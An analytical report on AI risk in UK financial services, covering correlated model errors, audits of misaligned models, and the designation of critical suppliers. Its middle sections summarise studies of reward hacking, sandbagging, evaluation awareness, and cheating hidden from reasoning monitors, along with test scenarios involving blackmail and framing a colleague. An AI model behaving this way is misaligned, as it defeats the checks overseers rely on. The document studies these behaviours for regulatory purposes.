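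Suppose a bank's AI agents clear fraud alerts and can read one another's closed cases. An automated check accepts any case with a completed form, so one agent fills in the form without investigating, and others copy the method. This seems quite plausible within a bank. Spread between banks is more speculative, because banks don't usually let rivals' agents read their files. But the method could still spread through a shared industry database or a supplier's library of examples.

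The habit didn't always last. When the networks moved to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings also helped if they came early enough. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

### When every firm's share looks small

If a new scam got past all ten banks and cost each of them £400,000 in a week, criminals would have taken £4 million. But no bank would report an incident if each treated weekly losses below £1 million as routine. In the EU, where banks do the reporting, the authorities would then have no incident reports to compare across countries.

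If the banks share a designated supplier, UK regulators could reasonably expect that supplier to consider the combined harm, since their guidance uses a shared AI model as an example of a systemic risk. But the supplier may not know what each bank has lost. If the banks use ten different suppliers, each can say that its model is catching 98% of new scams, as promised. Every service is performing as intended, so the suppliers may have no disruption to report. A firm whose trading program has learned to collude has even less reason to report anything, because the program is making more money than expected.

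A regulator could look for shared blind spots by testing every model on the same 2,000 past frauds and comparing the failures. If two models each miss 20%, they should miss about 80 of the same frauds by chance. If they miss 300 of the same frauds, the correlation between their errors is about 0.7. This test would be fairly cheap, and Kim and colleagues point out that AI leaderboard operators already have the data for a similar one. Ross and colleagues want regulators to audit whole groups of models as well as individual ones. However, the comparison would not cover new scams, a limitation of any test on old frauds.

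Ordinary testing would not expose correlated errors, because each supplier tests only its own service. Ten suppliers could each correctly measure an error rate of 2% without learning whether their errors coincide. Similarly, testing one of Vaid's agents alone would have found only occasional cheating.

The remedy depends on how many suppliers there are. If the banks share a model, its supplier can correct it for all of them at once. If ten separate models have the same blind spot, a UK regulator would have to persuade or order several companies to fix it, some of which the Treasury might not have designated. Switching to a second model might achieve little if it fails on the same cases. For markets, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) suggests a blunter tool, circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. They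 can stop a rush to sell before anyone has worked out which models caused it, but they do nothing about fraud losses or a slow transfer of profits through collusion.

### The case for sharing a model

Banks choose the same few models largely because those models are better, and forcing some banks to use worse ones would lead to more errors. Suppose ten banks all face the same 50 new scams a year, and the best fraud model misses 1% of them while the alternatives miss 2%. If all ten banks use the best model, their total misses fall from ten a year to five, but those misses come from a single scam every two years that gets past every bank. Sharing the best model is still better than using ten fully independent ones unless a miss at all ten banks does more than twice as much harm as ten separate misses.

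The comparison favours sharing even more if the alternatives also make the same mistakes. Suppose ten models each miss 2% of scams, and half of each model's misses are scams that all ten miss. The shared model has the same 1% rate of joint failure, but each of the ten models also misses another 1% of scams. Evidence that different models make similar mistakes therefore weakens the case for diversity, because banks would be giving up accuracy for less protection than they expected.

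Kim and colleagues found some support for this in their hiring simulation. Employers as a group hired the best people when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models made more similar mistakes than randomly selected ones. Among the arrangements that used AI, employers did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. The result supports using the best models available, but not having everyone use the same one regardless of quality.

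A shared supplier can also learn faster. If ten banks send it their confirmed frauds, it sees a new pattern sooner than any one of them would, and a single update protects them all. But a bad update would also reach all ten overnight.

These arguments are strongest for fraud checks, where the total loss is mostly the sum of each bank's losses, and weaker for trading. If one fund sells by mistake, other investors can buy cheaply and the price recovers. But if ten funds sell together, the fall in price may force others to sell as well, so a shared model could do more damage even if it made half as many mistakes.

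## Misaligned models and the audits that look for them

A bank can catch a bad update by running the old and new versions of a model on the same cases and comparing the results. The comparison may not help if the model has pursued the wrong goal since the bank first used it. Both versions may have the same fault, and the bank has no earlier period of good behaviour to compare them with.

A model like this can have an excellent record. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that was supposed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital had taken them. Such a program gets most answers right as long as the same hospitals keep treating the sickest patients.

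### How a model learns the wrong thing

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, as it did in the GPT-4o update. The scores often come from a program called a grader, which can score only behaviour it can detect.

Suppose a developer trains a model to clear fraud alerts, and the grader checks only that the form was completed. A model that skips the investigation and writes something plausible finishes sooner and scores as well as one that investigates, so the training could reinforce either behavior.

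A model might also investigate properly only because it has learned that graders reward it. Højmark and colleagues call this "reward-seeking". A reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that is trying to do what the developer wants, as long as the grader rewards that behavior. The two may behave differently when the grader is flawed or absent, as it might be at a bank where nobody checks most closed alerts. Training on a wider range of tasks may not fix this, because a model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well on the new tasks too.

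### From cheating on tests to framing a colleague

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the effect with their own training tasks and Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from Meta.

Researchers changed the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail. The instructions also hinted at ways to cheat. The models that learned to cheat were doing so almost every time by the end of training.

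The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to the training problems. In one, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm. It learns from emails that the board will expand the firm's AI trading if one more human portfolio manager is caught breaking securities rules, and it could fabricate a violation. In another, the model could use blackmail to stop the company from installing a system that would detect misaligned models. An AI auditor put each model through a range of other scenarios and scored eight kinds of misbehaviour. Overall, misbehaviour rose as the models learned to cheat, but it did not rise in training runs where the model never learned to cheat.

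One simple remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another group found no measurable benefit from this remedy on the models it tested.

They also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. This seemed to work, as the model spoke favourably of cheating when questioned and defended that view in debate. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents. A supervisor who interviewed a model about its values could be misled in the same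 way, because its answers may not predict how later training will affect it.

### Whose wishes the model follows

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, found a way to distinguish a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developer wants. They used copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run meant to improve its abilities, which included no safety training.

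They trained each copy further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents about what various people wanted from AI models. In one version of the experiment, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other they said the reverse. The conflict mattered because a model trained on documents describing only the grader's preference might have inferred that everyone else shared it.

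The researchers then gave the model a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the work. They measured how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late copy usually sided with the grader over OpenAI's leadership in both versions. The early copy was much less sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

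They also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the late copy again followed the grader more than the early one did, though the increase was small or uncertain in some tests. To check their method, they applied it to three models they had deliberately trained to please, respectively, the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but it had trouble with the one trained to please users.

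The released version of o3 might behave better, since the copies in the experiment had no safety training. But Højmark and colleagues point out that safety training might teach a reward-seeking model only what graders reward in particular situations. The model would then pass more tests while still pursuing reward.

### A penalty that made the reasoning look cleaner

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for signs of misconduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share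 of cheats that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning cheating in the other run.

If there were 100 cheats at the start and the total also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned cheats would have risen from 11 to about 46. A reviewer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

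A supplier might well give a financial supervisor a chart like that as evidence of progress. The supervisor could conclude little from it without also knowing whether the supplier had trained the model on its reasoning.

### Would this happen in a bank?

A sceptic could say that these researchers were looking for bad behaviour and created the conditions for it. Nobody could honestly pass Jose and Stastny's programming tests, the o3 copies had no safety training, and Google never released the model from its small run. A bank's fraud model has a much narrower job. If it only returns a score, it can't break a promise or frame a colleague. The bank also eventually finds out which payments were fraudulent.

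This argument is good for models that only return scores, but weaker for a model that clears fraud alerts, because that work is more like the programming tasks in these studies. The model takes many steps, uses tools and may face only an automated check at the end. A bank would also probably use a general-purpose model, with any habits it acquired in training on other tasks.

Evidence also comes from publicly available models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR detected more cheating in it than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Some of Vaid's agents also cheated when they worked alone.

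A forum post, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, describes an agent built from an official Google tutorial. When a tool returned something unexpected, the agent broke an explicit rule and hid this from the user, although in its reasoning it had identified a way to comply. The post describes only one set-up, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

The sceptic is right that none of this laboratory evidence gives a rate that a bank could apply directly to its own fraud alerts. But a bank that lets a model close cases by itself has good reason to measure how often the model cheats.

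### Models can often recognise a test

The obvious way to measure this is to give the model invented fraud cases, but the model may recognise them as a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and programming sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to identify which were tests.

Each model's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's other models, which suggests that models will find tests easier to recognise unless testers make the tests more realistic.

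A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it while working or behave differently as a result, but there is evidence that some models do both. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with recognising a test changed how safely the models behaved.

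In one case, an outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. A financial supervisor who commissioned a similar review might also have to accept an inconclusive result. Outage drills don't have this problem, because a database can't detect a drill and change its behaviour in response.

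### Can auditors find a fault that somebody planted?

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by training a model to misbehave in a particular way and asking auditors to identify the behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this with 56 versions of Llama 3.3. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

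The auditor was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts of automated tests | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that adjusts the model's internal workings to encourage honesty | 22.3% |
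| Chat, plus another AI that writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Ordinary chat was often enough to expose behaviour that appeared in everyday answers, such as flattery. But with ordinary chat, the auditor identified a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64 attempts. Automated test transcripts raised this to 41, though they slightly lowered the success rate across all behaviours.

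Tools that examined or adjusted the models' internal workings raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models that were relatively easy to audit, but gave little or no benefit on harder ones. The most successful tool worked without access to the internals, but it needed a way to send the model plain text without the usual chat format, which a bank's supplier may not offer.

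These figures suggest that a clean audit should reassure a supervisor only somewhat. Suppose the supervisor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 35.5% of faults, a clean result lowers the chance of a fault to about 7%. If it finds 58%, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

But audits do raise false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, with outside partners. A small team of experts examined five models, two of which had been trained to hide some of their abilities during tests. After 160 hours of work with access to the models' internals, the team had classified only one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three that were not hiding anything. With another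 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than random guessing would get on average.

This test was hard because an opposing team had deliberately made the models with hidden abilities difficult to catch and the others look suspicious. A fault that arises by accident may be easier to find. The test was also about hidden abilities, so it doesn't directly measure how well experts can find hidden aims. But a false positive could lead a financial regulator to order twenty banks to stop using a model that was working properly.

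### What a review would need

In the UK, a supplier's annual self-assessment probably wouldn't reveal a misaligned model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outsiders are right to be sceptical when companies check their own work. But even an honest supplier could report that its model had passed every test without knowing that the model behaved differently outside those tests.

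A skilled-person review would have a better chance of finding a misaligned model, depending on the reviewer's access and expertise. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for the most advanced AI companies and give rough cost estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and obvious gaps in safety work | Anything that takes more skilled testing to bring out, or that the company conceals |
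| 2 | Several months, $1 million or more | Careless safety work and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample, and long-running concealment |
| 3 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion |

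Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the two highest levels weren't yet feasible. They thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 if companies and governments invested heavily.

The higher levels mainly give more confidence that the developer is telling the truth. This would help if the developer were hiding bad test results, but it doesn't establish what the model is pursuing. Even at level 3, auditors would face unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment methods. A review that takes several months may also finish after the supplier has replaced the model.

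Chat access alone would not be enough for a thorough alignment audit. Brundage and colleagues say that greater assurance will probably require access to the model's internals or permission to modify it. Auditors may also need versions of it without the usual safeguards, records of incidents and internal decisions, and interviews with staff. They would have to keep all this secure, because a leak could expose trade secrets.

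A supervisor who sees only documents and outputs can still ask useful questions:

- How often did the model cheat during training, and did the developer fix the graders that rewarded it? Jose and Stastny saw no increase in misbehaviour when models never learned to cheat.
- Did the training reward or penalise what the model wrote in its reasoning? If so, clean reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour.
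- How often did the model mention being tested, and did it behave differently when it did?
- Did outside experts examine the version that banks are using, and what access did they have?

Good answers wouldn't prove that the model was safe, but if the supplier couldn't answer, the supervisor would have a reason to commission a review.

Financial regulators may not have staff who can judge the answers. The UK AI Security Institute could help them decide what to ask for, or tell them how much confidence to place in a skilled person's report. It has run audits of this kind, and two of its researchers helped develop EvalDetectBench. It has also worked with Anthropic to test secure hardware that protects both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, though so far only on small systems outside commercial use. The institute would need help from banks, because an expert on AI models doesn't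 necessarily know what a proper fraud investigation looks like.

### Reopening closed cases

A bank can check the model's work without any special access by choosing closed alerts at random and having its staff investigate them again, using the original payment records rather than what the model wrote. Because the bank chooses the cases after the model has finished, the model can't predict which ones staff will examine.

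If the model skips the investigation in a share p of cases, and staff can always tell, the chance of finding at least one skipped case among n reopened ones is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model skips 1% of investigations, reopening 100 cases gives a 63% chance of finding one, and reopening 300 gives a 95% chance. At 100 cases a day, reopening 300 takes three days. This is much quicker than detecting a small rise in the error rate, because a single case can reveal the problem. But if the model skips only one investigation in 10,000, the bank would have to reopen about 30,000 cases for the same 95% chance, which would take 300 days. The bank would do better to concentrate on the cases where skipping would do the most harm.

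Someone then has to decide whether the fault must be reported. In the UK it plausibly counts as disruption, but it is hard to describe as an event, because it may have no start date other than the day the bank installed the model. The supplier's duty to be open with the regulators fits better, once the supplier knows about the fault. In the EU, the bank would face the same doubts about security and payment services as with a bad update. Developers may have separate reporting duties under AI laws.

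Rollback is also less useful here, because an older version of the model may have the same fault if the developer trained it similarly. The quickest solution is to stop the model from closing alerts and let it only make recommendations, provided the bank has enough staff to take over the decisions.

The developer could also train the model to stop skipping investigations, but the Google run showed that such training can remove the visible signs of misconduct while the misconduct continues. The bank should therefore check the corrected model by reopening more of its real cases, which the developer should not use for training.

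The bank would also have to deal with the alerts the model had already closed. If the model had closed 10,000 alerts a day for a year and skipped 1% of the investigations, there would be 36,500 uninvestigated alerts among 3.65 million. Staff would have to search the whole year's alerts, whereas after a bad update they can start from the date of the change.

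## The UK dispute over designating AI providers and stress-testing for AI

A UK regulator can commission a review of a supplier's model, or order the supplier to change it, only if the Treasury has designated that supplier. In early December 2026 the nine designated companies did not include Anthropic, OpenAI or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. MPs had asked for such designations in January, and for AI-specific stress tests. The Treasury has since designated the big cloud companies, and the Bank of England has described several kinds of AI testing, but little of this deals with a model that stays online but gets things wrong.

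### What MPs asked for and what they got

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) on 20 January. MPs concluded that the regulators were "not doing enough" and were exposing the public to potentially serious harm by waiting to see what happened. They wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. If the Treasury was slow, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee should use its formal power to make recommendations to it. The MPs also called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, so that firms would be ready for market shocks caused by AI.

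The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April in *AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label and emphasised that existing rules apply to AI (Wiles, 2026, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*). Lucy Rigby, still the minister responsible, said that the Treasury was gathering evidence on several companies and expected to make its first decisions that year. The FCA said it had deliberately avoided writing new rules for such a fast-moving technology, but agreed to publish examples of good practice.

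Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reported that Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, gave the Bank some credit but was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury". The regulators' rules had been in force for more than 15 months but did not yet bind anyone.

The Treasury may have been working on its first designations for months before it announced them on 10 July. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) says it would usually take about six months to act on a recommendation from the regulators, including three months for the company to make its case. If the Treasury kept to that timetable, it had the recommendations by about January, which still leaves a year with no visible activity.

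The first four companies designated were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and the regulators began overseeing them on 13 July. The Treasury acted because so many firms rely on the same four clouds, according to Stanciuc's *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (2026). Rachel Blake, who had replaced Rigby, told the committee that more designations would follow but the total would stay small. She added that designation implies no judgement about the quality or reliability of a company's services, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

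On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply investment software, market data, payments technology and trade processing. BlackRock told Wraight that it has provided investment technology to other institutions for over 20 years through its Aladdin platform. Investors use Aladdin to measure portfolio risk. If it is one of the services under oversight, the regulators already supervise a product that customers buy partly for its calculations. A bad risk calculation at many funds would raise much the same problems as a bad fraud score at many banks.

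The November list also shows that being American doesn't exempt a developer from designation. The Treasury designated the American entities BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. and Bloomberg L.P., and the regulators don't require an overseas supplier to set up a UK subsidiary.

MPs therefore got what they asked for on cloud providers but not on AI developers. If the regulators recommended designating an AI developer in December 2026, the Treasury would normally decide around June 2027.

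### Is a model sold through a cloud already covered?

If a bank buys Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, its supplier is a designated company, but most of the rules apply only to that company's systemic services. The Treasury designates a company as a whole, then tells it by letter which services the Treasury considers material. The UK government's 10 July announcement, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, names the four companies but not the services, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether hosted AI models are included.

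The authorities could decide that model hosting is systemic in its own right if enough banks used it for important work. They could also treat it as part of a larger group of services. Under the Bank of England's guidance, SS6/24, several services may count as one if disruption to one could disrupt the others. A cloud company's hosted models stop when its computing service stops, which is an argument for grouping them. But this argument applies only to outages, because a model that starts giving bad answers does not disrupt the computing service it runs on. Finally, a model could be a component of some other systemic service, such as payment processing.

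Even if hosted models are covered, Amazon didn't develop Claude and can't explain why a new version behaves differently. The regulators use the term "key nth-party provider" for a company or person in a critical third party's supply chain without whom at least one financial firm could not receive a systemic service.

Anthropic would be in Amazon's supply chain, because its model is an input to the service. It is less clear whether Anthropic is essential. Amazon could say that its service offers models from many developers and would keep running without any one of them. The regulators could reply that the definition refers to delivery to "one or more firms", and that a bank that has built its fraud checks around Claude can't replace it quickly. The regulators' argument seems stronger for a bank that relies on a single model in an important process than for one that already switches between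 models.

If Anthropic did qualify, Amazon would have to manage the risk and explain in its annual self-assessment what assurance it had obtained. It should also test what would happen if Anthropic's contribution failed. Anthropic would have no direct obligations to the regulators. Google's position is different because the same corporate group develops the Gemini models and sells them through Google Cloud.

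| How the bank buys the model | Getting information from the developer | Changing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini through Google Cloud | Regulators can ask other companies in Google's group directly | Regulators can give orders to Google Cloud |
| Claude through Amazon | Mainly through Amazon, which must take reasonable steps if Anthropic is a key nth-party provider | Regulators can order Amazon to change what it offers, but not order Anthropic to retrain the model |
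| Claude directly from Anthropic | No power under this regime | No power under this regime |

In the last case, Amazon may still provide the computers, but as Anthropic's supplier. This gap matters because the Claude faults of August 2025 mostly affected customers who bought directly from Anthropic.

### Should the Treasury designate a developer?

Before any designations, the FCA suggested that the regime could deal with more than a developer's outages. In a passage quoted in Pinsent Masons' *FCA*, it said the concept of a supplier's services was broad enough to cover "the systemic use of a common AI model", and gave as examples data bias and model robustness, which are properties of a running model. It added that AI suppliers could come within the regime if they became critical to the financial system.

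Banks' limited knowledge of the models they buy is probably the best reason to designate AI providers. The Bank and the FCA surveyed firms in 2026, and Wraight reported that 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of their third-party AI systems, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. About 81% relied on contracts and vendor assurances. Outside suppliers' share of the most important AI systems had risen from 35% in 2024 to 53%. A regulator with powers over the developer could check the assurances that all those firms rely on.

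Designation would also fill gaps that another group of MPs has identified for the whole economy. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the day after the November designations, lists among these gaps the lack of statutory access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous activity. Financial regulators already have versions of all these powers over a designated supplier, but only for its services to financial firms. If the Treasury designated several developers, the regulators could also order them all to take part in a single test for shared blind spots.

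Against this, the law doesn't let the Treasury designate a company just because its product is powerful or poorly understood. The Treasury must believe that failure or disruption of the company's services to financial firms could threaten stability or confidence. It has to consider how much essential activities depend on those services, and how many firms use them and of what type. In April the Financial Policy Committee found no evidence that firms were using generative AI or AI agents in ways that would create a systemic risk, according to Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. (Sarah Breeden is the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability.)

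Firms also seem less dependent on a few model developers than on a few cloud providers. In the 2024 survey, the three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of reported cloud providers but only 44% of model providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. The survey is old by AI standards, and different developers' models often make the same mistakes, so the 44% may understate the danger. But the figures suggest that losing one developer would hurt fewer firms than losing one cloud provider.

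Another objection is that financial regulators are the wrong bodies to supervise a general-purpose model. Sheldon Mills of the FCA thinks the UK should consider whether such models need regulating (Stanciuc, 2026, *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). In October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If that became law, a developer might reasonably ask why it needed a second overseer for its banking customers. Luke Scanlon, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, has warned that developers could face overlapping duties under the UK regime and the EU's AI Act.

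Designation also poses a diplomatic difficulty. The White House wants to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute tests them, Stan reported in September (*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The White House might also object to British financial regulators giving orders to these companies. The regulators are also consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of oversight, according to Financial News (*Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers*, 2026).

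The argument that banks don't yet depend heavily enough on AI was persuasive in April, but it weakens as they use AI more. The Financial Policy Committee itself expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. In the 2026 survey, 40% of respondents rated critical third-party dependencies as a high or severe concern, and 63% expected to within one to three years. The Treasury needs about six months to designate a company, which then has up to a year to carry out its first scenario tests. If regulators wait until a model is clearly indispensable, they may not see a test result for another 18 months.

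They could shorten this delay by preparing a recommendation now and agreeing in advance what evidence would justify sending it. That would respect the legal test and give developers fair notice. Most of the useful evidence, such as how many large banks use a model for payments, would come from the banks anyway.

### What a designated supplier has to test

A designated supplier must run scenario tests to check whether it can keep each systemic service within its maximum tolerable level of disruption after a severe but plausible event. The first tests are due within 12 months of designation, so the four cloud companies have until July 2027 and the other five until about November. After that, they should test at least once a year, and sooner if a new threat appears suddenly.

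The supplier has to assume that the disruption has already happened, rather than spend the exercise arguing about how likely it is or how to prevent it. This helps with AI, because a developer can't avoid a test by insisting that its model is too well trained to go wrong. But it also makes it easy to skip the hardest part, which is noticing the problem. A drill usually starts with an announcement that a system is down. If a drill for a misbehaving model starts with an announcement that the model is misbehaving, the supplier doesn't learn how long it would have taken to notice.

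A scenario is plausible if it is consistent with past events. Suppliers may extrapolate from those events to reflect known trends and draw on incidents and near misses at similar companies. A bad update easily meets this standard, given GPT-4o's sycophancy and the faults in Claude and Claude Code. A scenario in which a model secretly skips investigations at a bank is harder to justify because most of the evidence comes from laboratories, but reports of cheating by publicly available models make it a reasonable extrapolation.

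The regulators also list kinds of incident that suppliers should regularly test for. Most involve something being lost, damaged or unavailable, though several could cover a model's behaviour.

| Kind of incident on the regulators' list | A behavioural version |
|---|---|
| Disruption at a key nth-party provider | A developer's model gets worse and the cloud company keeps serving it |
| Loss or reduced provision of technology | A model becomes less accurate, if "reduced provision" stretches that far |
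| Deletion, manipulation or compromise of data and other assets | A model with access to a bank's records falsifies them, as a malicious employee might |
| Unavailable buildings, staff or systems | None, though it would show what happens if a bank has to switch a model off |
| Disruption to energy, infrastructure or networks | None |
| Disruption during a planned change or major update | A new version makes more mistakes than the old one |

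The last entry fits best. A supplier could meet it by rehearsing an update that crashes its servers, but the wording also allows it to rehearse one that makes a model less accurate. The entry on data would suit a misaligned model that can act as well as advise, since the regulators already mention malicious insiders there. None of the entries suits correlated errors very well, because each supplier tests only disruption to its own operations.

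The supplier chooses the scenarios, but it should run a particular one if the regulators ask. It should show its plans beforehand to the regulators and to the firms that use its systemic services, and afterwards tell the regulators about any scenario in which it couldn't stay within its limit. If that limit covers only hours without service, though, a supplier could run a scenario with a bad update and pass without fixing anything, because the model never stopped running.

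The regulators suggest ways to make a test harder, such as making more services unavailable, extending the outage, or adding a public holiday or hostile press coverage. For a model, the equivalents of a longer outage would be a higher error rate or a longer delay before anyone notices the errors, but suppliers would have to think of these themselves.

A separate duty may prove more useful. Within a year of designation, and at least every two years after that, a supplier must rehearse its incident-handling plan with a representative sample of its customers. A supplier can rehearse an outage alone, because it can see whether its own machines have recovered, but it needs the banks to rehearse for a bad fraud model, because their staff check the model's decisions and their customers lose money. Banks don't have to take part, but the regulators say taking part is in their interest and consistent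 with their existing obligations.

### What the Bank of England is testing

The committee wanted something broader than suppliers' own drills. Breeden agreed in her April letter that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI. She described three kinds of work that could feed into the Bank's wider testing, but did not promise a separate AI stress test.

One kind of AI stress test looks at the economy and financial markets. The Bank is studying what might happen as companies invest in AI and adopt it, so that its general stress tests cover a wide enough range of outcomes. It has been concerned about a sharp fall in the price of AI-related shares, especially as AI companies borrow more to build infrastructure. Investors had also sold software shares earlier in 2026 because they feared AI would ruin some companies' businesses. These risks are serious, but they have little to do with how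 a bank's own models behave, and a bank that used no AI could fail such a test.

The Bank is also adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry group that the Bank co-chairs, has published two scenarios to help firms prepare, both about attackers using new AI technology. The focus on attacks is understandable. In the week when the replies came out, large UK banks were discussing Anthropic's Mythos model with regulators and security officials because it had found software vulnerabilities that had gone unnoticed for decades. But a supplier that takes its AI scenario from the industry group would rehearse only an attack, and might believe that it had prepared for AI risks in general.

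The third kind of work comes closest to testing for a behavioural failure. The Bank is working with authorities in other countries to develop simulations that find out when AI trading agents would herd and make a market shock worse. The simulations could also explore whether giving agents different objectives would help. They should reveal more about markets than experiments on single models do, but they won't show whether a particular firm would notice its trading agent behaving badly, or how quickly the firm could stop it.

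The Financial Policy Committee asked the Bank and the FCA to look further at AI agents in payments and markets. The AI Consortium, which brings the two regulators together with outside experts and companies, was due to report in 2026 on topics including concentration among model suppliers and how quickly AI could spread a market shock. According to Wiles, the FCA lets firms experiment with AI in a test environment and offers live testing, which could reveal problems before a firm relies on a model.

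An ordinary stress test already measures whether a bank has enough capital to survive a large loss, whether the cause is a model, a flood or a dishonest trader, so no special AI test is needed for that. But an ordinary test usually takes the size of the loss as given. When a model misbehaves, the size of the loss depends largely on factors such as how soon somebody notices, whether banks warn one another and how fast they can reverse the bad decisions. A useful AI stress test would measure those factors.

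### A stress scenario for a model that stays online

An AI stress test could involve twenty banks that use the same hosted model to sort fraud alerts. The model handles 10,000 alerts a day at each bank, or 200,000 in all, and closes those it classifies as harmless. It currently closes 2% of all alerts wrongly, an error rate the banks accept.

The scenario starts on the evening before a bank-holiday weekend, when the developer releases a new version of its model through a designated cloud company. The new version closes an additional 3% of all alerts, which the old version would have left open. Two-thirds of those closures are wrong, so the share of all alerts wrongly closed rises from 2% to 4%. The service has no downtime, and the notes on each closed case look as thorough as before.

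**Delay before detection.** Nobody tells the banks' fraud teams when the change will come. Each bank rechecks 100 randomly chosen alerts a day. By the earlier calculation for sampling errors, a bank working alone needs about 11 days to be reasonably sure that the error rate has doubled, provided it has enough checks from before the update. If all twenty banks pool their results, they have 2,000 checks a day and need only one day.

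All twenty banks have the fault from the first night. Suppose that after someone raises the alarm, they need three days to identify the update as the cause and restore the old version.

To find decisions to reverse, the banks rerun the closed alerts on the old version, and staff review every case it would have left open. Each bank can spare 30 investigators, who each review 20 alerts a day.

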